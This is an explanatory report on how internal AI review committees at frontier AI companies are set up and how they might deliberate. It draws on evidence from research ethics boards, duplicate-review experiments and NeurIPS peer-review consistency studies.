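# Membership rotation and deliberation in internal AI review committees: evidence from research ethics boards

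## What internal AI review committees are and why ethics boards are the comparison

A review committee at an AI company is a standing group that assesses a new model or project and either approves it or advises the people who will decide. It applies the company's own safety policy. Companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, at which the company's rules call for stronger safeguards. Nine also state when the company would hold back a release, and eight state when it would stop developing a model.

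Somebody has to apply rules of this kind, because test results seldom settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, bases that finding partly on "a holistic judgment" of all the evidence. How well a group makes such judgments may depend on how long its members serve, who picks them, how many cases they handle, and whose claims they accept without checking. AI companies publish almost nothing about these matters.

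Hospitals and universities have run similar bodies, called ethics boards, for half a century. These boards must approve research on people or animals before it starts. Those that review human research are called institutional review boards in the US and research ethics committees in the UK. Researchers have observed and recorded their meetings, and have sent the same application to several boards to compare their responses. Nobody has published similar studies of company committees, so ethics boards provide the closest available evidence.

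### Training, use by staff, release

A company can have its committee review a model during training, before its own staff use it, or before outsiders use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards by the same three stages.

Release is the most familiar of the three. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on what a model can do and another on its planned safeguards. A committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reads both and recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides.

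Staff use a model before customers do, and this carries its own risks because a model used inside the company may have access to systems that no customer can reach. If a model could automate serious cyberattacks, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

The decision to continue training is newer. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches "Critical", the higher of its two thresholds, and for more than a year no OpenAI model did. In August 2026 the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company was also holding back its largest planned run, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September it rated a model Critical for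 the first time, for cybersecurity, in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Anyone who reviews training has to judge a model that is still changing, probably more than once.

### Who appoints and who decides

Some companies have no committee for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) covers the policies of twelve companies. Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy. Google DeepMind's referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". Microsoft's gave authority over risk to designated senior executives. Microsoft also had an advisory committee called Aether, which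 *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes alongside Meta's Oversight Board. The Oversight Board sits outside the company and rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI models. It is a rare example of a body whose decisions bind the company that set it up.

| Body | Who appoints | Length of term | Do its decisions bind? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
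| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | One year, renewable | No; leadership decides | Test results and reasons for major releases; the group's discussions are undisclosed |
| Google DeepMind: unnamed governance bodies (2025 policy) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | List of tracked capabilities; no commitment to publish test results |
| Microsoft: designated executives (2025 policy), Aether committee (as of 2023) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Executives decide; Aether advises | Each model's capabilities, limits, relevant tests and risk rating |
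| Anthropic: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, no committee vote (2025 policy) | Undisclosed for the officer | Undisclosed | Yes; the two decide | Summaries of evaluations |
| Meta: Oversight Board, external, content only (as of 2023) | Trustees whom Meta appoints; the board selects later members | Three years, renewable twice | Yes, on content | Rulings on cases; no minutes |

Some of this is changing. Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. In August, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework, although the company still used it to classify Astra in September.

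None of the committees in the table is known to have the power to stop a model. At OpenAI, the board of directors' Safety and Security Committee holds that power instead. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave this committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns are dealt with. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has testified in court that it formally requested a delay twice, according to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026).

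*Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, by ARC Evals (the group that became METR), describes a committee with powers between a veto and private advice. Its members could not bind the organisation, but they could criticise its decisions in public. By contrast, a company in the table that ignores its advisers can expect nobody outside to hear about it.

### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI also tried to quantify what the policies promise. They drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each from 0 to 100 per cent. They gave firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others checked all the scores for consistency between companies.

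Risk governance was one of four equally weighted parts. It covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, as well as audit, oversight by the board of directors, workplace culture and openness. The median score was 20 per cent. Anthropic came first with 49, followed by the Emirati company G42 with 38 and OpenAI with 35. Microsoft scored 24, NVIDIA 23, Amazon 22, Naver 17, xAI 16, Meta 15, Google DeepMind 11, Magic 10 and Cohere 7. A company that copied the best existing promise on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent, 55 points above the median, which was the widest such gap of the four parts. The researchers suggest this is because banks and nuclear operators worked out good governance long ago and AI companies have not yet adopted it, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

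The companies did best at setting out a procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent for this. They did much worse at giving anyone the standing to object. Seven scored 10 per cent or less for having a function that can challenge management, and seven scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group earned it 90 per cent, the highest mark for an advisory committee, but OpenAI scored only 50 per cent for the ability to challenge management because its leadership can decide without the group.

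The researchers scored written policies rather than practice, so a company can do well with a good policy it ignores, or badly with a thin policy despite good habits. They also scored only whether a promise was present, not how well the arrangement works. The 90 per cent therefore means that OpenAI's policy describes a committee with a defined task. The score doesn't measure whether the committee's members read the reports, argue, or change their minds. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came second on governance.

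### Design choices

Schuett and colleagues ask how a company should set up an AI ethics board. They use the term broadly, for any collective body, internal or external, meant to promote ethical behaviour in an organisation. They describe five choices: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and what resources it has.

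An external board is legally separate from the company, so it can sign a contract that makes its decisions enforceable, and its members feel less internal pressure. But it sees mostly what the company chooses to show it. An internal committee learns more, and more easily, because its members know the people and the culture. However, management can disband it, its decisions are not legally enforceable, and its members have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

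The paper argues that a board stays more independent if it picks its own later members, since a company that picks them can shift the board's direction over time. It also recommends a rule against removing members for the substance of their decisions. Short renewable terms would weaken that rule, because whoever makes the appointments could wait a few months for a troublesome member's term to end. But a member who never leaves can become too comfortable with the people under review, and the paper does not settle which danger is greater. It argues from examples and general reasoning, and does not test whether any particular board design changes decisions.

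### How an ethics board works

Ethics review developed after the Second World War to protect people from unethical research (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015, *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*). In the United States, the push for a law came in 1972, when the press revealed that the Public Health Service had spent forty years observing Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. A third party should review a study before it begins because the scientist wants it to go ahead and the participant usually cannot judge its dangers.

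The main American rules are in a federal regulation called the Common Rule. A board must have at least five members, including at least one scientist, at least one non-scientist, and at least one unaffiliated member, meaning someone who has no tie to the institution and whose immediate family has none. The same person can be both the non-scientist and the unaffiliated member, so a board can lawfully consist of four scientists employed by the institution and one local resident. Members may not take part in reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest, except to answer questions. The regulation doesn't limit how long members may serve.

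To approve a study, the board must find that the researchers have kept risks as low as sound design allows and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It must also find that the researchers will select participants fairly, obtain and document informed consent, monitor incoming data for signs of harm where needed, and protect privacy. Participants who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children or prisoners, need extra safeguards. Board members rely largely on their own judgment to decide whether risks are reasonable and selection is fair.

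A typical review begins when the researcher submits a description of the study, the consent form and any material that participants will see. Office staff check that the file is complete and sort it by risk. Some low-risk studies are exempt, and for others the chair or an experienced member can approve the study alone but cannot refuse it. The full board considers the rest at a meeting. Many boards assign each application to a primary reviewer, who reads it closely and presents it to the other members, most of whom have read it less thoroughly. The members discuss it and vote. A majority of the membership must be present, including at least one non-scientist, and approval requires a majority of those present. The board can approve the study, ask for changes, postpone the decision or refuse. It then writes to the researcher, who often revises the application and resubmits it. The board can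 still suspend the study after approving it.

### Consistency, correctness, independence

People who ask whether ethics boards "work" may be asking any of three questions, and the research answers them very unequally.

Consistency is how often different committees, or the same committee at different times, reach the same decision on the same case. Researchers can measure it by giving two boards the same applications. Raw agreement overstates consistency, because two boards that each approve 90 per cent of applications at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Some studies therefore report kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce.

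Boards with similar members, the same forms and the same gaps in their knowledge can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove that a decision was correct. Two boards that always agree could have any error rate from zero to 100 per cent. Disagreement is more informative, because if a case has one right answer and two boards split on it, at least one of them is wrong. Two boards that split on 30 per cent of such cases must therefore have an average error rate of at least 15 per cent.

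Hardly anyone has measured whether ethics boards make correct decisions. Nicholls and colleagues collected 198 empirical studies of ethics review published up to 2014 and found no controlled trial of any review procedure. Sixteen of the studies discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term in a measurable way. Only seven looked at research participants, whom ethics review exists to protect. The studies mostly measured things that are easy to count, such as days to a decision, the make-up of boards and the variation between them.

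Independence is the ability to reach and hold a judgment against the wishes of those who appoint, pay or depend on the committee. Agreement between committees does not prove independence either, and can even result from a lack of it, since committees that fear the same funder will tend to reach the same verdict. A long run of approvals could mean either that the members gave in or that the applications were good. Useful evidence comes from cases where the committee and the people above it wanted different things. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays is such evidence, though it comes from the committee's own chair and concerns directors rather than employees.

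### Limits of the comparison

Under the Common Rule, officials at an institution may block a study that its ethics board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has rejected. A company's AI review committee mostly advises. This difference probably affects how the people under review behave, as well as the final decision. A scientist who needs approval to start has to answer the board's questions, but a product team has less reason to answer a committee's questions if the chief executive can overrule it. Findings on how ethics board members deliberate are therefore likely to apply to company committees better than findings on how applicants respond to review.

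Ethics boards also apply a public rule that they did not write, whereas a company writes its own policy and can change it. Stelling and colleagues saw xAI and Google DeepMind revise their frameworks during the assessment, and some of the revisions weakened commitments without a clear explanation. California's Senate Bill 53 narrows this gap a little by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation, but the company still decides most of what the framework contains.

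Ethics boards and company committees also consider different harms. Under the Common Rule, boards weigh the risks of the study itself and leave out the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A company committee exists mostly to consider those effects. OpenAI calls a harm "severe" if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Evidence from ethics boards can show how a group handles a badly worded consent form or a risky drug dose, but it offers much less guidance on a remote catastrophe that no member has ever seen.

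Lastly, a hospital's board reviews many similar studies, so its members can learn from the last fifty drug trials when they read the next. A company committee reviews far fewer major models, each unlike the one before and often more capable. It has less chance to form habits, good or bad, and outsiders have almost no repeated cases from which to measure its consistency. The lighter workload may be an advantage, because a committee with only a few large decisions a year can give each of them more time than a busy hospital board can.

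## The same study sent to many committees: consistency exercises in England

England's Health Research Authority oversees 67 ethics boards and tests their consistency by giving many of them the same application. AI companies lack such repeated cases. A few times a year, the authority takes a real application that one board has already decided, gets the researchers' permission, and sends it to about twenty other boards. Each board discusses it at an ordinary meeting and returns its minutes to a coordinator, who compares them. The authority calls this Shared Ethical Debate and uses the results to plan guidance and training. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed two of these exercises, along with a "mystery shopper" test in which the boards did not know they were being compared.

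These boards have more reason to agree than most because they answer to one authority, follow the same procedures and write their minutes under the same ten headings, such as consent and the balance of risk and benefit. A board has up to eighteen members, including lay members, who have no scientific training in the field. It meets monthly and considers about six studies in four hours. Its opinion can be favourable, unfavourable or provisional, meaning the board wants changes or answers before it will approve the study.

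### Herbal medicine and a sleeping box

One of the shared applications proposed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. Of the fifteen boards that reviewed it, nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. Fourteen queried the study's aims and outcomes, and ten raised concerns about side effects or worsening infections. The researchers had made an effort to find a regulated supply of the herbs, but five boards still wanted evidence of approval from the medicines regulator. Trace and Kolstoe could not tell from the minutes why some boards refused the trial when others only asked for changes.

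The other application was for a small study of a box meant to make it safer for newborn babies to sleep beside their parents. Of the twenty boards that reviewed it, fifteen gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The boards that refused objected on the grounds of the box's safety or the inclusion of vulnerable young mothers. Some other boards thought the research needed to include these mothers.

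The boards agreed even less about what to discuss. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in the minutes into themes and found 130 for the herbal medicine trial. Only eight of these came up at more than half the boards. The sleeping box produced 87 themes, and fourteen came up at half the boards or more.

Both exercises differed from ordinary review in ways that may have affected the results. The boards knew that nothing depended on their opinions, and some commented at unusual length while others wrote very little. They also could not question the researchers, whereas in ordinary review a board that gives a provisional opinion corresponds with the researchers before approving or refusing the study.

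### The transfusion trial

The mystery shopper test in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* (Gale, Hyde and Modi, 2016) avoided both problems. The researchers were planning a real trial in premature babies who need blood transfusions. Some British doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them. Nobody knew which practice carried less risk of a gut disease that affects about one in twenty very premature babies and kills about a third of those who get it. The researchers wanted to randomly assign about 4,500 babies to one practice or the other. They also proposed opt-out consent, in which staff would explain the trial to the parents and the baby would take part unless the parents objected.

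The Health Research Authority asked 88 boards whether they would accept a blind comparison, and 27 agreed. Gale and colleagues sent the same application to twelve of them, avoiding boards that shared an administrator, who might have noticed the duplicate. Four administrators noticed anyway, and the authority asked them not to tell their members. The researchers attended some meetings, answered questions by telephone during others, and standardised their written replies so that every board had the same information. They accepted the boards' minor requests but defended opt-out consent throughout.

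One board refused the trial outright. The other eleven asked for written answers, after which nine approved it and two refused. All three refusals were about opt-out consent, which one board called "recruitment without consent". Another accepted that opt-out consent could sometimes be justified, but not in this trial. One board that approved the trial had at first written that the arrangement did not seem ethical, but changed its mind when it saw more evidence.

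Six of the twelve boards specialised in research on children. Five of those approved the trial, as did four of the other six. Specialist knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain the split, although twelve boards are too few to rule out some effect.

Later events did not settle which boards were right. The trial went ahead with opt-out consent, under the protocol published as *The WHEAT pilot trial*. Most of the health professionals interviewed for *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process* considered this ethically acceptable, but in practice they asked parents for a spoken yes, partly because they had to record one and partly from habit.

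### The chance that two boards disagree

A researcher in England normally applies to a single board, so it matters how much the verdict depends on which board that is. One measure is how often two boards picked at random would disagree. Among *n* boards there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. If *a* boards gave one verdict and *b* gave the other, *a* × *b* of those pairs disagree. For the herbal medicine trial, 9 × 6 = 54 of the 105 pairs disagree, or 51 per cent.

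| Application | Boards | Verdicts | Pairs that disagree | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 54 of 105 (51%) | 0.23 |
| Infant sleeping box | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 75 of 190 (39%) | 0.35 |
| Blood transfusion trial | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable (final) | 27 of 66 (41%) | 0.32 |

Of all possible pairs of the fifteen boards, 51 per cent disagreed about the herbal medicine trial. This is close to the maximum, since even an eight-to-seven split would produce only 53 per cent. If there was a right answer, at least six boards missed it.

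The percentages for the herbal medicine and the sleeping box compare the boards' first responses, whereas the figure for the transfusion trial compares final decisions. In the first round, one board refused the transfusion trial and eleven asked for more information, so only 11 of the 66 pairs of boards disagreed, or 17 per cent. Disagreement rose to 41 per cent after the boards had read the researchers' answers, because the requests had postponed a dispute about consent that the answers could not resolve. Correspondence could therefore have raised the other two figures as easily as lowered them.

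None of these figures is a general rate of disagreement for English boards. All 105 pairs concern the same application, and a different application would have produced a different figure. These applications were also unusually contentious. Many boards doubted whether a placebo comparison makes sense for alternative medicine, and Gale and colleagues included opt-out consent to find out whether boards would accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten applications are routine and only 5 per cent of pairs disagree on them, while 51 per cent disagree on the rest. The overall rate would then be just under 10 per cent. Measuring the real rate would require a random sample of ordinary applications, each reviewed by at least two boards.

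### The consistency score

Trace and Kolstoe also wanted to measure how far boards notice the same issues. They defined a "top theme" as one that more than half the boards raised, though in practice they also counted themes raised by exactly half. A board's consistency score is the share of its themes that were top themes. A board that raises twenty themes, five of them top themes, scores 0.25.

The averages were 0.23 for the herbal medicine, 0.35 for the sleeping box and 0.32 for the transfusion trial. On average, 65 to 77 per cent of the points a board raised were ones that most other boards left out. Across all the exercises, only one board scored above 0.5. Trace and Kolstoe think the herbal medicine score was lowest because that study was the most contentious, and they advise against comparing boards that reviewed different applications.

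A more basic problem is that the score penalises thoroughness. In the transfusion trial, one board raised 26 themes, including seven top themes, and another raised 11, including three. Both scored 0.27, although the first had covered more than twice as many of the widely shared concerns. The highest score, 0.60, went to a board that raised only ten themes. Every board mentioned opt-out consent, so a board that raised nothing else would have received the maximum score of 1.

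Trace and Kolstoe did not distinguish praise from criticism, so a board that welcomed opt-out consent and a board that condemned it would appear to agree. Trace and Kolstoe also gave every theme the same weight. Typing errors and formatting were among the top themes for the sleeping box, and a serious danger that only one board spotted would have lowered that board's score. The score also depends on the minutes, which varied in quality and did not show who spoke or how the discussion developed. At best, it measures whether boards discussed similar topics. It would be a poor target for a committee that wanted to improve, because the easiest way to increase it is to raise fewer issues.

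### Animal research reviewed twice

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, came closer to the design needed to estimate a general rate. They drew a random sample of 50 American ethics boards that review animal research. Each board supplied three animal behaviour studies it had recently reviewed, and each of the 150 studies then went to another board in the sample for a second review. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one board turned a study down, the other had approved it.

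The two reviews were not equivalent, so the result may not reflect pure chance. The original boards had approved 98 per cent of these studies, according to Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012) in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, a critical paper with an author at the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. The original boards therefore refused about three of the 150 studies, too few to show whether outsiders would have refused the same ones. Outside boards approved far fewer, as Rice (2011) points out in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*. The reviewers also judged 61 per cent of the studies to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals.

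Rice, an anaesthetist, concludes that boards favour their own colleagues, but there are other possible explanations. According to a 2001 note in the journal *Animal Welfare*, Plous and Herzog acknowledged that boards were harsher when giving a second opinion, but thought this explained only part of the result. The encyclopedia entry *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* mentions an objection from some animal researchers, that a board relies on knowing how experienced its own scientists are. Local knowledge and favouritism would both make a home board, such as any company's review committee, more lenient, and this study design cannot separate their effects.

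*Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* (Varga, 2013) reports that the boards agreed on only one aspect of the studies they rated, the pain that the animals could expect. Pain was also the only aspect for which they had detailed criteria. Varga describes an earlier test, from 1989, in which the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser sent four invented studies to 32 boards. Those boards mostly agreed that the researchers should do more to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to judge whether the use of animals was justified. The criteria may not fully explain the agreement about pain, because pain may be easier to judge than scientific value. Still, these results give some reason to expect more consistency from a company whose capability thresholds come with detailed tests than from one that relies on an overall judgment.

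### AI papers judged by two panels

NeurIPS, a major AI research conference, has run two experiments that also used random samples. Its reviewers judge whether papers are worth presenting, not whether they are safe, but many have the same training as members of AI companies' review committees.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the selection in 2014. They took a random tenth of the 1,678 submissions, divided the reviewers into two groups, and had a panel from each group judge every paper in the sample. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the results in detail for 166 papers. Both panels accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26 per cent.

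By 2021 the conference was more than five times as large, and many researchers suspected that its decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They copied a random tenth of the papers and gave each copy to a separate panel, without telling the reviewers about the duplicates. Of the 882 papers still under consideration when the first reviews came out, the panels disagreed on 203, or 23 per cent. Panels that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35 per cent. This gives a kappa of about 0.35 out of a possible 1. The equivalent for 2014 is 0.31, so growth had not made the decisions noticeably more arbitrary.

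The 23 per cent figure slightly understates how often the panels disagreed, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after reading the first reviews, before either panel had decided. Without those papers, the panels disagreed on 27 per cent. In both years, each panel would have rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed senior reviewers what the other panel had written about papers on which the two panels had disagreed. In 48 per cent of the replies, the reviewer called the paper borderline, in 45 per cent the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the reviewer thought the other panel was right. Sometimes one panel had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. On 24 papers, every member of one panel wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject.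 Opinions can converge during discussion, so a unanimous committee may look more certain than the case warrants.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which is the part of the process most like a review committee's work. One set of panels flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Almost every paper had no flag from either panel, so raw agreement was 96 per cent, but kappa was only about 0.11. Two review committees that rarely object could likewise agree about nearly every model and still almost never object to the same one.

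Cortes and Lawrence looked for the source of the disagreement in about 6,000 scores from 2014. They treated each score as the sum of three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general generosity + the reviewer's personal view of this paper

Judgments that reviewers shared had a variance of 1.28, differences in generosity 0.24, and opinions that other reviewers did not share 1.27. After correction for generosity, these unshared opinions made up about half the variation in scores. The model implies a correlation of 0.50 between the average scores of two panels, or 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), and the measured correlation was 0.55. Since much of the inconsistency came from individual taste, a company could expect something similar wherever its committee members weigh the same facts differently.

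They also checked the reviewers' judgment against later events, which is rare in this field. Seven years on, reviewers' scores had no correlation with citations for accepted papers, but did for rejected ones. The reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not tell which good ones would matter. Citations are a crude measure of a paper's worth, but ethics boards have nothing comparable, because nobody can observe what would have happened in a study that a board refused.

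### Whether committees should agree

Some ethicists dispute the exercises' premise that disagreement between committees is a fault. In *Should the Decisions of Institutional Review Boards Be Consistent?*, Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019) describe a dilemma for anyone who regularly makes complex moral decisions. Fixed rules would make a board's decisions consistent but leave out many morally relevant facts, while discretion would let the board consider those facts but lead to different decisions in similar cases. They compare ethics review with criminal sentencing, where judges face the same choice, and favour discretion with some safeguards to limit the inconsistency.

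Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin had defended variation earlier, in *Research Ethics Committees: Differences and Moral Judgement* (2004). They argued that boards have no access to a single moral truth that their decisions could match, and that a fair process matters as well as the result. But they thought boards should eliminate differences that come from carelessness or conflicts of interest. Cortes and Lawrence make the more practical argument that committees will always make some mistakes, and if they all make the same ones, a certain kind of paper may never be accepted anywhere.

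The main reply is that inconsistency can be unfair. Trace and Kolstoe warn that participants in one study may get a protection that participants in a similar study do not. Inconsistency also harms applicants when one board demands changes that another would not have mentioned. Gale and colleagues add that inconsistency can damage trust, and they want the authority to publish a searchable collection of past decisions so that boards could use them as precedent.

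Variation also helps persistent applicants. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who consider a refusal unjustified to apply to a different board, which the Health Research Authority allows. In their test, nine of twelve boards approved the trial, so a researcher who drew one at random had a 75 per cent chance of approval. The chance of drawing two refusing boards in a row was 3/12 × 2/11, or about 5 per cent, so a second attempt would raise the chance of approval to about 95 per cent. When boards differ and applicants can try again, the more permissive boards decide most of the contested cases.

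The defence of variation works best for disputes like the one over opt-out consent, where boards had the same facts but gave different weight to parents' choice and the trial's value. It does not excuse a panel that missed an incorrect proof. It is also hard to apply to frontier models. If an ethics board wrongly refuses a study, another board may approve it, and if it wrongly approves one, the harm falls mostly on that study's participants. A company's decision to release a model applies to everyone at once, and no second committee can protect some of them by being more cautious.

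### How a company could test its own committee

A company with a single review committee has no other committee to compare it with, but it could copy the NeurIPS design by having two panels judge the same model without seeing each other's work. There is no public sign that any AI company does this.

The company would divide the committee into two panels with a similar mix of expertise, each with its own chair, and give both the same file. Each panel would write down its verdict, main reasons and confidence before either learned the other's decision. The team that built the model should answer both panels' questions in one shared document. At NeurIPS, some authors put more effort into answering whichever panel seemed more likely to accept their paper, which may have distorted the results.

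Full blinding would be difficult, because members of a small committee would notice that half their colleagues were reading the same file. The company could instead recruit a second panel from former members or qualified staff in other departments. It could also show the committee an old case again after most members had changed, provided the new members did not know the original decision. Invented cases, like Dresser's, are easier to keep secret and to repeat, but members who know that no release depends on their answer may read them less carefully.

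The company should decide in advance what to do when the panels disagree. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either panel wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, and this let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. That rule was reasonable for a conference, where accepting a mediocre paper does little harm. A company worried about dangerous models would do better to hold a release if either panel objects, until the two have met and resolved the objection. The duplicate review would then be a safeguard as well as a measurement. At NeurIPS, it led the organisers to reject four papers that one panel had been ready to accept.

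The small number of reviews would be a bigger obstacle than the extra work. NeurIPS duplicated the review of a tenth of its papers, which added about a tenth more work and produced hundreds of comparisons. If a company reviewed six major models in a year and its panels disagreed on two, the observed disagreement rate would be 33 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. The company could get more comparisons from each review by looking at the panels' answers to separate questions, such as whether the model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks and whether each safeguard is adequate. It could also include smaller decisions, such as changes to safeguards on a model already in use.

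Even a good result would not show whether a home board is lenient, since two panels of employees may be lenient in the same way. To find out, the company would have to give some of the files to a panel of outsiders, as Plous and Herzog did with the animal studies, and see whether the outsiders were harsher.

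## Recorded ethics board meetings at ten US medical centres: who speaks and what is discussed

Minutes rarely show who raised a point and cannot show which issues went unraised, so a team led by the sociologist Charles Lidz recorded ethics board meetings. The team recorded two meetings at each of ten leading American medical research centres between November 2006 and July 2009, at which the boards considered 104 applications. It transcribed the recordings, read the applications, and interviewed chairs, reviewers and office staff.

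Coders then labelled what people said by topic and noted each speaker's role. Their codebook, UMass Medical School's *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Practices*, has separate labels for a drug's side effects and for social harms, such as a driver losing work because a sponsor learns about past crashes. It also separates complaints that a consent form left out a risk from complaints about an incomplete sentence, so the researchers could tell whether a board was discussing the form's content or its grammar.

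### Who spoke

Reviewers and chairs did nearly all the talking. *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009), a summary of early findings, reported that other members joined in "only under unusual circumstances". *The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern at eight centres. It notes that boards average 15 members or more in some surveys, although the law requires only five, and suggests that smaller boards might do the work just as well.

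That suggestion goes beyond the recordings, because nobody tried a smaller board. A member who says nothing about most applications may be the only person able to see a problem in another, and a reviewer may prepare more carefully for fourteen people than for four.

Counting speeches can give a misleading picture of unaffiliated members, also called community members. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, analysed the 17 meetings that these members attended. Community members were seldom primary reviewers and felt hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they said less than other members did. They played a markedly greater part when they had no assigned role, and then concentrated on what investigators would tell participants. They seemed to offer a non-scientist's view of the proposed research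 more than the views of any particular community.

Profession also affects how much members speak on the expert panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medical devices. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* covers 49 meetings. After adjustment for other characteristics, biostatisticians spoke 373 more words than physicians did, and other non-physicians spoke 213 fewer. Women spoke 187 fewer words than men. A committee with a good mix of expertise can therefore still hear much more from some kinds of expert than from others.

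### Legal criteria that boards never mentioned

Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2012), in *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?*, identified the Common Rule approval criteria that each application had not adequately addressed, then checked whether anyone had raised them at the meeting.

| Criterion | Applications that fell short | Of these, never mentioned at the meeting |
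|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Comparison of risks and benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Minimising risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable participants | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Boards did fairly well on minimising risk. According to Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, 82 of the 104 applications lacked enough information about it, and boards raised the matter in 65 of those cases but left it unresolved in two. They did much worse at comparing risks with benefits. Only 13 applications made an adequate comparison, and boards discussed it for another 39. For the remaining 52, half the total, neither the application nor the meeting supplied one. Lidz told Relias Media that boards often take a study's benefit for granted. An AI company's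 review committee could easily do the same, since its members' colleagues have spent months building the model and expect it to be useful.

Informed consent came up in 102 of the 104 reviews, and boards questioned it or asked for changes in 92. In Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?*, Lidz recalled that one board member who heard about the results said their own board spent all its time "fussing about the wording of the consent form". The recordings don't establish that consent displaced other topics, because the 102 reviews include any that mentioned it, however briefly. In its early results in 2009, the team found that boards gave most of their attention to minimising risk and to the quality of the research, and spent less time than expected on revising consent forms.

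A better explanation may be that some criteria are easier to discuss. Every member has the consent form and can judge whether it is clear. To compare risks with benefits, members have to estimate how much researchers will learn from a study, which Lidz called a really hard question for a board.

### Silence before and during the meeting

Silence at a meeting may be harmless. Members may say nothing because they agree, or because somebody dealt with the matter beforehand.

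Lidz and colleagues counted only applications that had failed to address the criterion, so the table leaves out cases where a board kept quiet because the paperwork was already good enough. However, the coders decided which applications had failed, and some board members may reasonably have been satisfied with less.

Office staff could also have fixed problems before the meeting. The researchers interviewed the staff about this work, but Lidz argued that the committee itself needs to assess the legal criteria. He would let staff handle privacy, for example, if the board had a policy for it and the chair checked the results. Without such an arrangement, the members cannot know whether the staff examined a criterion or assumed that the board would.

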